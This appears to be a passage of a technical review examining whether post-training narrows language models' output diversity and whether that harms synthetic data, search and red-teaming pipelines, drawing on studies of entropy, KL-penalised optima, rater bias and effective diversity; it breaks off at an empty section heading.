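# Does the loss of output diversity in aligned language models undermine synthetic data and search pipelines?

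## Background: post-training and the pipelines that draw many samples

Diversity loss is the drop in variety among a language model's answers after developers train it to be useful. A base model, trained only to predict text, gives varied answers to a repeated question, and many of them are poor. Post-training, which is all the training that follows, makes the answers more reliable but also more alike. Someone who asks a question once will hardly notice this, but engineers who draw thousands or millions of samples from one model will. They often need varied samples to build training data, search for the solution to a hard problem, or probe another model for weaknesses. Researchers disagree about how much diversity loss harms this work.

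### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, draws one at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text before choosing the next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A prompt therefore determines a distribution over possible answers rather than a single answer. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) describes generation as a walk down a tree that branches at every token.

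Temperature (T) is a setting that reshapes this distribution when the model runs, without retraining. In effect, it raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. Temperatures below 1 favour the likely tokens even more, and temperatures above 1 make the probabilities more equal.

Entropy measures how widely probability is spread across the possible answers: H = −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each answer and ln is the natural logarithm. When one answer is certain, entropy is 0. When four answers are equally likely, it is ln 4, about 1.39. The effective number of answers, e^H, is the number of equally likely answers that would have the same entropy. In the invented example below, a prompt asks for the name of a fruit, and only four answers, each one token long, have nonzero probability.

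| | Apple | Pear | Mango | Fig | Entropy | Effective number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model, T = 1 | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 1.28 | 3.6 |
| Base model, T = 0.5 | 53% | 30% | 13% | 3% | 1.08 | 2.9 |
| After post-training, T = 1 | 97% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0.17 | 1.2 |
| After post-training, T = 2 | 77% | 8% | 8% | 8% | 0.80 | 2.2 |

A model that answers "apple" 97 times in 100 shows mode collapse, which means it gives nearly the same answer each time even though many answers would be acceptable. Doubling the temperature restores some variety, but the model still answers "apple" three times in four. In longer text, the higher temperature applies to every token, so it also makes wrong digits and broken sentences more likely.

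Many pipelines add a cut-off called top-p, which keeps only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. At a top-p of 0.95, the post-trained model in the table can only output "apple". This value is ordinary, and Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) used it for all their measurements in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*

Yang and colleagues measured the effective number in real models, averaging it over the tokens of an answer. Post-training cut the number of plausible next tokens by a factor of two to five, and at the start of an answer it could fall from 12 to 1.2. They also tested the effect of sampling settings on science and mathematics questions from the exam benchmark MMLU. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 and removing a top-p cut-off of 0.9 lowered the accuracy of the base model Llama-3-70B by 14.5 points. Its post-trained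 version lost 2.6 points because it had so few plausible tokens to choose from. The difference was much smaller in the 8-billion-parameter models, where the base model lost 17 points and the post-trained one 12.5.

### The training stages, and the word "alignment"

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sorts post-training into three methods. One of these, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the model to imitate example answers. A base model asked for the capital of France may continue with questions about Germany and Italy, but after SFT it answers "Paris". SFT raises the probability of the example answer and, taken to its limit, would leave no probability for any other answer.

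Preference tuning trains a language model on judgements of which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a reward model to predict those judgements, then train the language model to produce answers with high predicted reward. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and fits the language model directly to the judged pairs. Both methods aim to maximize the expected reward minus a KL penalty. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution has moved from that of a reference model, usually its own earlier version. A large β keeps the model close to the reference.

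*Tulu 3* (2024), which documents an open post-training recipe, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a check. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, describes the check as a program that returns 1 if the final answer matches the reference or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Some later versions also drop the KL penalty.

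The mix of post-training methods has shifted considerably. The Tülu 3 recipe used about a million example answers, about a million preference pairs and only about 10,000 RLVR prompts. DeepSeek's R1 then made large-scale RLVR on reasoning problems the main stage. According to Lambert, by 2026 several laboratories were training separate specialists with SFT and reinforcement learning, then merging their skills into one final model.

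Most studies of diversity call all of this "alignment", but the term covers very different kinds of training. Yang and colleagues call a model aligned if it has been through instruction tuning and RLHF. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models with every intermediate stage open to inspection, so diversity researchers often use them. Most branches of the family run SFT, DPO and RLVR in that order. Another branch, RL-Zero, applies RLVR straight to the base model, in some versions with rewards for mathematics or code alone, which carry no information about values or safety. By contrast, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained models towards one side of cultural-value disagreements, such as individualism against collectivism. The claim that alignment reduces diversity could refer to either kind of training, so it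 means little unless the stage is specified. "Aligned model" is still a useful term for any model that has been through post-training.

Dierking and colleagues also separate two kinds of narrowing. A model may favour one view by default but still argue another when asked, or it may have lost the ability to switch, which is more serious because rewriting the prompt may not help. In their experiments, the trained view took over the default answers early, and with further training the models also got worse at following an instruction to take the opposite view. The training was deliberately one-sided, unlike that of deployed models, so the experiments show that models can lose the ability to switch, but not how often this happens in practice.

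### Measuring variety

Entropy requires access to the model's probabilities. Most studies instead collect a set of answers and measure the texts.

The oldest measures of diversity count word sequences. Distinct-n divides the number of different n-word sequences in a set of answers by the total number, so less repetition gives a higher score. Other measures use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes for a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Mean embedding distance is the average distance between the embeddings of two answers, taken over all pairs.

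The two approaches can move in opposite directions. Suppose a model explains twice why a shop closed:

- "The owner went to prison." / "The owner went to Portugal."
- "The owner went bankrupt." / "Its proprietor ran out of money."

The first pair gives two reasons in ten words, six of them distinct, so its distinct-1 score is 0.6. The second pair gives one reason twice, in ten words that are all distinct, and scores the maximum of 1.0. An embedding model might assign a similarity in meaning of 0.3 to the first pair and 0.9 to the second (invented but plausible values), which would make the mean distance 0.7 for the first and 0.1 for the second.

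Karouzos and colleagues found this pattern in Olmo 3. On a set of story prompts, a length-corrected metric similar to distinct-n rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the finished reasoning model, while mean embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The stories used more varied wording but were more alike in meaning, so a study that relied on word counts alone would have reported a gain in diversity.

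Raising the temperature may also vary wording more than content. For *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, Tevet and Berant (2020) asked people to write sets of replies whose content varied either a lot or very little, but whose wording always varied. Human raters could tell the two kinds of set apart, but distinct-n did not separate them. Because distinct-n did track changes in temperature well, Tevet and Berant concluded that temperature mostly changes a text's form rather than its meaning. They used GPT-2-era generators, but a rise in distinct-n at higher temperatures still does not by itself show that the content is more varied.

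*The Vendi Score* (Friedman and Dieng, 2022) borrows from ecology to extend the effective number to texts. Its score is based on a table of similarities between all n answers. After the table is divided by n, its eigenvalues add up to one, as probabilities do, and the score is e raised to their entropy. It ranges from 1 (all answers identical) to n (all completely dissimilar). For two answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2, so the two reasons above score about 1.9 and the two paraphrases about 1.2.

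The Vendi score tracks the number of different kinds of answer more clearly than average dissimilarity does. In a large sample split evenly among two, four or eight wholly different kinds, the Vendi score is 2, 4 and 8, while the average dissimilarity is 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. The average flattens out as the number of kinds grows, which makes it less useful to someone running a pipeline who might need to know whether it produces eight kinds or eighty. When both measures use the same embeddings, though, their agreement is not independent confirmation, as Karouzos and colleagues point out about their own results.

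*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 embedding measures on collections of items, varying one property at a time: the number of categories, how evenly the items were spread among them, or how far apart the categories were. Mean pairwise distance, the most popular measure, did worse than several alternatives on all three. Each collection held 10,000 items, so the ranking may not apply to sixteen answers to one prompt, but small differences in mean distance are still somewhat suspect.

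None of these measures accounts for the quality of the answers, so random text scores very well. Some researchers therefore prefer effective diversity, which counts only the variety among acceptable outputs.

### Five kinds of pipeline

**Synthetic training data.** Developers use one model to write training examples for another. Models now write prompts, answer them, judge the answers and filter the results. Stanford's Alpaca dataset (2023) had 52,000 examples and around 10 million tokens, while OpenThoughts 3 (2025) had more than a million examples and around 10 billion tokens. Variety in such a dataset means breadth of topics, skills and styles, and much of it can come from the prompts. A developer with a million different prompts may need only one answer to each, in which case it matters less whether the model would give similar answers if it were asked the same prompt repeatedly.

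In **recursive training**, each generation of models learns from text that earlier generations wrote, either by design or because such text has spread across the web. Variety in the training text helps preserve rare cases. If a fact appears in one document in ten thousand, a sample of ten thousand documents has a 37% chance of missing it, and a model trained only on a sample that misses it cannot learn it. Model collapse is the degradation that builds up over generations as rare material disappears and errors compound. Mode collapse, despite the similar name, describes the answers of a single model and does not require successive generations. Lambert associates model collapse mainly with unfiltered, repetitive output from a single model.

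Best-of-n sampling, tree search and majority voting all use extra computation on a single problem. Best-of-n draws n samples and keeps the one that a scorer ranks highest. In tree search, the model proposes several next steps for a partial solution, a scorer ranks them, and the search continues from the most promising. Majority voting takes the most frequent answer. A verifier is a test, proof checker or model that judges whether an output is correct or good enough. With a reliable verifier, the pipeline needs only one success among many failures, and more varied samples give it more chances to find one.

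The usual metric is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples solves the problem. If each sample succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a success rate of 5% gives a pass@16 of 56%. Two models with the same average success rate can have very different pass@k. A model that solves every problem half the time and a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest both score 50% with one sample, but with sixteen samples the first reaches almost 100% and the second stays at 50%. Best-of-n can match pass@n only if its scorer ranks a correct answer first whenever the samples include one.

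In idea generation, a user asks for a list of product names, plots or research hypotheses and picks from it later. These tasks seldom have a correct answer or a reliable verifier. The user mainly wants variety, since rewordings of the same idea add nothing.

In automated red-teaming, one model writes inputs meant to make a target model misbehave, and a judge, often another model, decides which attempts worked. Developers want high coverage, which is the share of failure types that the attacks reach. An attacker that finds one weakness and keeps exploiting it can have a high success rate but very low coverage.

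### What "undermine" could mean

A loss of output diversity could put some results out of a pipeline's reach, no matter how many samples it draws. A language model gives every token a probability above zero, but a top-p cut-off reduces the probability of unlikely tokens to zero, and a one-in-a-billion chance is also zero for practical purposes.

Perhaps more often, a pipeline needs more samples to get the same result. If post-training lowers the probability that a sample takes the right approach to a problem from 10% to 1%, the pipeline needs 299 samples instead of 29 for a 95% chance of seeing that approach at least once. Whether that is serious depends on the price of a sample and on how many easier problems post-training has made solvable at the first attempt.

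A gap in coverage is harder to detect. The pipeline returns as many outputs as ever and each one scores well, but a whole category is missing, such as a dialect absent from a training set or a type of attack that nobody tried. Checking the outputs one by one will not reveal the gap. An engineer has to compare the whole set with an outside list of what it should contain, and no complete list exists for ideas or unknown failures.

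## The case that alignment leaves pipelines short of variety

Some researchers think that diversity loss follows from the way developers train models, so every pipeline that needs varied samples will suffer from it. Several groups have each supplied part of the argument, which has three premises:

1. Post-training concentrates a model's probability on fewer answers.
2. The answers that lose probability include good ones.
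3. Drawing more samples cannot recover those answers at a reasonable cost.

The first premise has strong experimental support. The other two depend much more on the task and on how far the training goes.

### How much the probability concentrates

Yang and colleagues tested the first premise with the branching factor, the measure they used to find that post-training cuts the number of plausible next tokens by a factor of two to five. It equals e^(H/N), where H is the entropy of the model's distribution over answers and N is the answer's length in tokens. This is the Nth root of e^H, the effective number of answers. They estimated it from 50 sampled answers per prompt, using base and aligned versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 on tasks from exam questions to news articles and stories. Alignment changed the branching factor far more than model size, model generation or the amount of information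 in the prompt did.

They also measured each stage of an openly released RLHF pipeline. On story prompts, its base model had a branching factor of 4.05. SFT cut this to 2.35, and then either DPO or PPO (a standard reinforcement learning algorithm) cut it to 2.17. So imitating example answers caused most of the narrowing here, although in the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model DPO narrowed output more than SFT did. This fits poorly with the pessimistic case, because most of its theory concerns preference tuning and reinforcement learning.

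The branching factor counts tokens rather than ideas. A 100-token answer with a branching factor of 1.2 still has effectively 1.2^100 versions, or about 83 million, but most of these may be rewordings of a few ideas. The gap between base and aligned models depends on the sampling settings. At a temperature of 0.6, on science and mathematics questions, the branching factor of Llama-3-70B was 1.31 before post-training and 1.28 after.

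Yang and colleagues think that narrowing also makes it risky to branch off late in an answer, which would matter for tree search. They had an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model rewrite its own answers from the 25th or the 200th token onward, and accuracy fell sharply. The drop is hard to interpret because a new continuation from the same model at the same settings should be right as often, on average, as the original. Some difference in the set-up probably contributed to it.

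### Tasks where every answer is equally good

A lower branching factor would do no harm if only bad answers had disappeared. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, partly ruled this out by testing models on tasks that call for unpredictable answers. At 8 and 70 billion parameters, they compared the Llama 3.1 base model with four aligned versions: three stages of the Tülu 3 recipe and Meta's Llama-Instruct.

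In the simplest task, West and Potts had each model pick a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 picks per model. All eleven numbers are valid, so a model that stops producing some of them has lost good answers. The base models picked fairly evenly, with a mild preference for 7. On a standard measure, the aligned models were roughly ten times further from an even spread, and Llama-Instruct picked 7 most of the time. Post-training seems to have exaggerated the base model's existing preference. Every 70-billion-parameter model picked less evenly than its smaller counterpart.

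The models then played 500 ten-round games of rock-paper-scissors, as well as a version of hide-and-seek. Their opponent could see their probabilities and always countered the most likely move, so a predictable player would lose. The table gives the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses for the larger models.

| Player | Rock-paper-scissors | Hide-and-seek |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 71.4 |
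| Base model | −15.0 | 51.0 |
| Tülu 3 after SFT | −21.3 | 6.2 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | −34.0 | −30.2 |
| Tülu 3, full recipe | −33.6 | −33.6 |
| Llama-Instruct | −50.1 | −38.0 |

Few pipelines need random numbers, and those that do can call a random number generator. The tasks are still useful because they measure variety separately from quality. They are good evidence that post-training can remove valid answers, but they cannot show how often this happens in ordinary work.

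Asking for several outputs in a single answer may reduce the problem. When West and Potts asked for ten numbers at once, the larger Tülu models used the eleven numbers more evenly than the base model did. Their sequences were still not random, because they rarely repeated a number, while random sequences of ten most often contain three repeats. But avoiding repeats would help a pipeline meant to cover many topics. At 8 billion parameters, however, the base model still used the numbers far more evenly than any of its aligned versions.

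In a small poetry contest, people compared poems on four topics by the base model, Llama-Instruct and the full Tülu 3 model, all with 70 billion parameters. They rated the base model's poem the most original on all four topics and the most pleasant on none. They preferred its poem on one topic, but its poems had the lowest median rank for preference. So whether post-training removed good poems depends on whether the user values originality more than the average rater does.

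### The optimum of KL-penalised training

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) trace the loss of good answers to the KL-penalized training objective itself. They consider the model that would result from maximizing this objective perfectly.

Let π(y) be the probability that the trained model gives answer y, π_ref(y) its probability under the reference model, and R(y) its reward. For a single prompt, the objective is

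Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

The probabilities must add up to one. A Lagrange multiplier λ enforces this constraint, as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) lays out step by step. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

R(y) − β(ln[π(y) / π_ref(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for π(y) gives the optimum, known as a Gibbs distribution:

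π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(R(y)/β)

The perfectly trained model thus keeps the reference model's probabilities but multiplies each by an exponential function of the reward. To compare two answers, divide one probability by the other:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] · exp([R(y₁) − R(y₂)] / β)

The table applies this to two cases. In the first, the reference model gives both answers equally often, but their rewards differ by 0.1. In the second, the rewards are equal, but the reference model gives one answer nine times as often as the other.

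| Odds at the optimum | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal reference probability, reward gap 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 | 7.4 to 1 | 22,000 to 1 | about 10^43 to 1 |
| Equal rewards, reference odds 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 |

GX-Chen and colleagues call a β of 0.001 common. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) puts the usual range for RLHF and DPO at 0.01 to 0.1. According to Lambert, one current open training codebase uses 0.05, and many RLVR recipes have no KL penalty. These values are not directly comparable, because only the ratio of the reward gap to β matters. Multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect on the optimum as dividing β by ten.

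The first row of the table is the stronger evidence for the pessimists. A reward model might score two good stories 0.1 apart only because of noise in its training data, and with a β of 0.01 the optimum would almost eliminate the lower-scoring one. A larger β would keep both stories but also more of the bad ones. It can also make the optimum favour the worse of two good answers. In a toy example by GX-Chen and colleagues, the reference model favoured an answer with reward 0.75 over a rarer one with reward 1, and the optimum favoured the rarer answer only when β was below about 0.13.

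The second row applies to RLVR, where every correct answer usually gets the same reward. GX-Chen and colleagues object, correctly, that a rare correct answer stays rare relative to a common one, whatever the value of β. But the optimum also removes wrong answers, so both correct ones become more frequent. Suppose a base model solves a problem with a common method 9% of the time, with a rare method 1% of the time, and otherwise fails. With a small β, the optimum gives about 90% to the common method and 10% to the rare one. Finding the rare method would then take only about a tenth as many samples. If RLVR makes rare solutions harder to find in practice, the KL-penalised optimum cannot be the reason.

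Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, instead attribute the diversity loss to the usual penalty, reverse KL, which is often said to settle on one peak of a distribution and ignore the rest. GX-Chen and colleagues disagree. They show that this reputation comes from fitting very simple distributions, and that a flexible model can reach a solution with one peak or several under either forward or reverse KL. The number of peaks depends mainly on β, the rewards and the reference probabilities.

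### Raters who favour typical and popular answers

The rewards in preference tuning come from human judgements, and these may themselves favour sameness. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, start from psychological research showing that people like text that is familiar and easy to process. They call the resulting tilt in preference data typicality bias, and they model the reward, apart from noise, as

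r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π_ref(y)

Here r_true is the real usefulness of the answer. A base model gives typical text a higher probability, so ln π_ref(y) serves as a measure of typicality, and α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the Gibbs optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ · exp(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

When answers are equally useful, the bias favours the one that was already most common, and the exponent γ alone determines how strongly. If the base model gives three such answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a γ of 2 squares them, and rescaling gives about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. As γ increases, the first answer's probability approaches 1.

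Zhang and colleagues looked for this bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, then tested whether raters found the more typical answer more helpful. Raters did, and the estimate of α was 0.57 using one base model to measure typicality and 0.65 using another. But the more typical answers may also have been clearer or more complete, in which case part of α reflects a real difference in quality.

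One also cannot simply divide the fitted α by the β of a real training run, because Zhang and colleagues measured typicality per token and rewards on HelpSteer's rating scale, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer and the reward model's own scale. Substituting α = 0.57 and β = 0.1 directly gives a γ of 6.7, which would raise the first answer in the example from 50% to 97%. If the bias instead acts on the average per token, γ is only about 1.06 for answers of 100 tokens, which would hardly change the probabilities. The test supports the existence of the bias but provides little information about its size in deployed models.

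Zhang and colleagues also measured variety at each training stage of the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. The mean embedding distance between its poems was 45.4% in the base model, 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO. The drop after DPO fits their account, but the larger drop after SFT needs a different explanation because SFT does not use preference judgements. Their remedy is to prompt the model for several answers with their probabilities, which requires no change to training.

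Slocum and colleagues consider what happens when raters disagree. If a share p of raters prefer one answer to another, the standard RLHF reward model, Bradley–Terry, gives that answer a reward higher by ln[p/(1 − p)]. If the two answers have equal reference probabilities, the model's odds at the optimum are the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β, or [p/(1 − p)]^(1/β). When 80% of raters prefer one answer, their odds are 4 to 1. At β = 0.1, the model's odds become 4^10, or about a million to 1, so it gives the majority's answer 99.9999% of the time.

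They extend this to problem-solving with a geometry example. Suppose 60% of the preferred solutions use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates, but a particular problem can be solved only with coordinates. A model that matched these shares would need six samples for a 95% chance of trying coordinates. At the optimum with β = 0.1, coordinates appear in only 1.7% of samples, so the model would need 175.

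Amplifying the majority is useful when the minority is mistaken, just as a majority vote is. In the human preference dataset that Slocum and colleagues used for their chat experiments, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and much of this disagreement was probably random error.

### A rival explanation: the expected reward

All of these results concern the optimum of an objective with a KL penalty. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, instead attribute mode collapse to the expected reward itself (called expected return in reinforcement learning) and the path training takes. The expected reward weights each outcome by its current probability, so training most strongly reinforces good outcomes that the model already produces often.

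They analyse an idealised model that chooses directly among a fixed set of outcomes and learns without sampling noise. Each outcome has a probability p and an advantage a, which is its reward minus the model's average reward. The log odds of outcome 1 over outcome 2 change at the rate p₁a₁ − p₂a₂. Two correct outcomes with equal rewards have equal advantages, so the more probable one pulls ahead, and its lead grows faster as it widens.

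A model might give correct answer A 30% of the time, correct answer B 10% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. If training follows this equation, the odds of A over B rise from 3 to 1 to about 8 to 1 when the error rate has fallen to 10%, and to about 24 to 1 when it reaches 1%, which leaves B with a probability of about 4%. At the KL-penalised optimum with a small β, the odds would stay at 3 to 1 and B would reach 25%. Sinha and colleagues describe the collapse as inevitable and the growth of the odds as exponential. In this example the odds grow more slowly than exponentially, because the advantage of a correct answer shrinks towards zero as the errors disappear.

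The experiments used GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each answer against others drawn for the same prompt. In a small grid world, two destinations earned the same reward, but 35 paths led to one and only 7 to the other. The model reached both destinations early in training, but by the end it went to the one with 35 paths almost every time, even though training included an incentive for randomness.

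They then trained language models on three kinds of puzzle with many valid answers and counted how many each model found. After GRPO, the models found 16%, 32% and 9.5% of the valid answers, and further sampling soon stopped producing new ones. Dividing each reward by how often its outcome appeared raised the figures to 44%, 90% and 61%. Ordinary training therefore left many reachable answers unused, but the experiment does not show that training removed them, because it compared training methods with each other and not with the model before training.

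The two explanations are compatible. Without a KL penalty, every way of dividing probability among equally rewarded answers scores the same under the objective, so the division depends on the path of training. A KL penalty pulls the odds among those answers back towards those of the reference model, though a weak penalty may need more training to do this than developers give it. Many RLVR recipes have dropped the penalty, so the account by Sinha and colleagues probably describes them better.

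It also fits a result that the KL-penalised optimum cannot explain. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe how RLVR often improves single-attempt accuracy while making pass@k worse. Removing wrong answers while keeping the correct ones in proportion would improve both. *Anchored Policy Optimization*, also on RLVR, reports that the probability of valid alternatives vanishes during training.

### Whether more samples can recover the lost answers

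A mathematical objection to the pessimistic case is that a KL penalty rules out collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents a formal result that the model "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution". The optimal model's probabilities are proportional to the reference model's multiplied by exp(R/β). This factor is never zero, so if the reference model gives every answer some probability, the optimal model does too.

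The first part is correct, but a probability above zero can still be far too small to matter. A 95% chance of seeing a rare answer requires roughly 3/p samples, where p is the answer's probability. The table applies this formula to the cases above, assuming equal reference probabilities.

| Case | Probability of the rarer answer | Samples for a 95% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60/40 split, no amplification | 40% | 6 |
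| 60/40 split, β = 0.1 | 1.7% | 175 |
| Reward gap of 0.1, β = 0.01 | 1 in 22,000 | 66,000 |
| 80/20 split, β = 0.1 | 1 in a million | 3.1 million |
| 60/40 split, β = 0.01 | 1 in 4 × 10^17 | 10^18 |

A laboratory might pay for 66,000 attempts at one important theorem, but no one would pay for that many on each of a million training prompts. Researchers therefore distinguish what a model could produce in principle from its empirical support, the answers that appear in a realistic number of samples. *SAGE* (2026), a training method for mathematical reasoning, is designed to expand this empirical support.

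The higher figures in the table are worst cases, though. They are calculated as if training reached its optimum and each answer were a single outcome. A method such as coordinate geometry can be written out in many ways, and a sample counts if it contains any of them.

The one direct test, by Slocum and colleagues, found a much smaller effect. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with DPO at β = 0.1 and drew 128 answers to each of 200 grade-school mathematics problems. They compared it with a model trained under a modified penalty that preserves more variety. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On the hardest ones, the DPO model needed 128 samples to match what the more varied model achieved with 84, or about one and a half times as many. The full effect of narrowing could be larger, since the comparison model had also been through post-training, but this experiment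 showed nothing close to a factor of thousands.

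## The case that most of the lost variety was bad output

The loss of diversity harms synthetic data and search pipelines only if post-training removes good answers. Some researchers accept that the output narrows but think most of what disappears is broken code, off-topic text and half-finished answers. Pipelines that draw many samples nearly always filter them, so they would have discarded this material anyway. If they are right, engineers should measure how many different acceptable outputs a given number of samples yields, rather than raw diversity.

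*Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) reports a preliminary experiment that compared the base and aligned versions of Llama-3-8B on ten answers per prompt. The base version was 3.15 times as diverse, measured by the number of clusters its answers formed, while the aligned version scored 5.95 times as high on quality, a result the paper calls a dilemma. Some of the base model's clusters presumably contained only bad answers, so an engineer can't tell from these figures which model would leave more distinct good answers after filtering.

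Effective diversity combines quality and variety in one number, the product of two shares:

distinct valid outputs / samples = (valid outputs / samples) × (distinct valid outputs / valid outputs)

An invented example with 100 samples from each model:

| | Valid | Distinct and valid | Share of valid outputs that are distinct | Effective diversity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 20 | 18 | 90% | 0.18 |
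| Aligned model | 95 | 40 | 42% | 0.40 |

The aligned model repeats outputs far more often but still produces more than twice as many usable ones for the pipeline. Whether real models behave like this depends on how much post-training improves validity and how much repetition it adds. On tasks such as picking a random number, nearly every answer is already valid, so post-training has almost no room to improve validity but can still reduce variety.

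### What disappeared from Llama 2's answers

Lake, Choi and Durrett made an early version of this argument in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024). They compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with Llama 2 Chat, its aligned version, on 434 questions about controversial topics and 50 open-ended questions from online forums. They drew five answers per question from each model and measured similarity by vocabulary overlap.

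The aligned model's answers were more alike, with average similarity rising from 0.17 to 0.36 on the controversial questions and from 0.11 to 0.34 on the forum questions. They were also about eleven times as long on the controversial questions and nearly four times as long on the forum questions. Long texts about one topic tend to share more words than short ones, so length alone may account for part of the rise.

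To see what was lost, Lake and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the helpfulness of five base-model answers to each forum question and judge how fully an aligned model's answer covered the information in each. Base answers with information that the aligned answer lacked were usually unhelpful. One was a block of JSON in reply to an ordinary question. The aligned answer covered most of what the helpful base answers contained.

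A single answer from the aligned model could therefore contain content that the base model had spread over several answers. On the controversial questions, most base-model answers argued either yes or no, while the aligned model usually presented both sides. Lake and colleagues describe this as a move from distributional pluralism, in which different answers express different views, to Overton pluralism, in which one answer covers the range of reasonable views.

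That is good for someone who reads one answer, but less clearly good for a pipeline. A developer who wants a thousand essays, half arguing each side, could get them by sampling from the base model and sorting the results. The aligned model would tend to produce a thousand balanced essays with much the same content, unless the prompt assigned a side. For brainstorming, though, one long answer with ten suggestions may be as useful as ten short answers.

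The study is also weak evidence about rare answers. A useful idea that the base model produces once in a hundred attempts would appear in only about 5% of five-answer sets, and sampling at a temperature of 0.5 made rare ideas even less likely. GPT-4 rated whole answers, so it could have rated a rambling reply unhelpful even if it contained one good suggestion. Karouzos and colleagues later tested the point more directly in Olmo 3 by measuring the errors removed separately from the correct answers lost.

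Lake and colleagues also tried to recover the aligned model's behaviour from the base model by prompting alone. They gave the base model example answers from the aligned model and a summary of the answer they wanted. On the forum questions, the closest of five base-model samples reached a similarity of 0.33 to an aligned answer, close to the average similarity of 0.34 between two aligned answers. This supports the idea that post-training mostly selects from what the base model can already do, but it doesn't show whether the selection left out anything valuable.

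### Counting programs that run

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this argument with measurements in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*. They wanted a task with many possible answers that a computer could check, so they rewrote 108 competitive programming problems as open-ended ones. Each prompt describes an input, such as a list of tuples of four real numbers, and asks for a function that may do anything with it.

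They ran each program on a fixed set of test inputs. A program is valid if it finishes without an error and gives an output for every input. Two valid programs count as the same if their outputs match on all the inputs, however differently the code is written. With K samples per prompt, the score is

effective diversity = (number of different behaviours among valid programs) / K

Shypula and colleagues used K = 32 and compared base, SFT, DPO and RL versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 models, including the Tülu models built on them, at roughly 7 or 8 billion parameters and at 70 billion. They prompted each model in three ways: with no examples, with two examples, and with two examples and an instruction to describe the function first.

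The table gives their effect sizes for code as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.8 counts as large. A positive number means the later training stage scored higher, and parentheses mark differences that were not statistically significant.

| Comparison | Share of valid programs | Effective diversity | Embedding diversity | Variety among valid programs only |
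| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base to SFT | 1.37 | 1.36 | (−0.42) | not reported |
| SFT to DPO | (0.51) | (0.39) | −1.52 | (−0.71) |
| SFT to RL | 3.19 | 2.49 | −2.29 | −3.12 |
| DPO to RL | (0.10) | (−0.14) | (−0.01) | (−0.43) |

The preference-tuned models scored much lower than the SFT models on embedding diversity, which ignores quality. The RL models scored much higher than the SFT models on effective diversity, because many more of their programs ran. The SFT-to-RL comparison uses three pairs of Tülu 3 models with three prompts each. The reported p-value of 0.004 is the lowest the test can give with nine comparisons, so the RL model had higher effective diversity in all nine. It also had less variety among its valid programs in every comparison.

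The gain in the SFT-to-RL row includes the effect of DPO, because Tülu 3's RL models are its DPO models with further training. The step from DPO to RL added no measurable gain. The SFT-to-DPO effect is probably smaller because only that comparison includes the older Tülu 2 models.

In this study, preference-tuned models produced more different valid programs per 32 samples than SFT models, but their valid programs repeated each other more, with an effect size of −1.31. Karouzos and colleagues' summary, that preference-tuned models "retain higher diversity among high-quality outputs", is true only of the first measure. The pessimists are therefore right that preference tuning narrows the good output too, but for a pipeline that draws 32 samples, the larger supply of working programs outweighs the narrowing.

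### The result for stories is weaker

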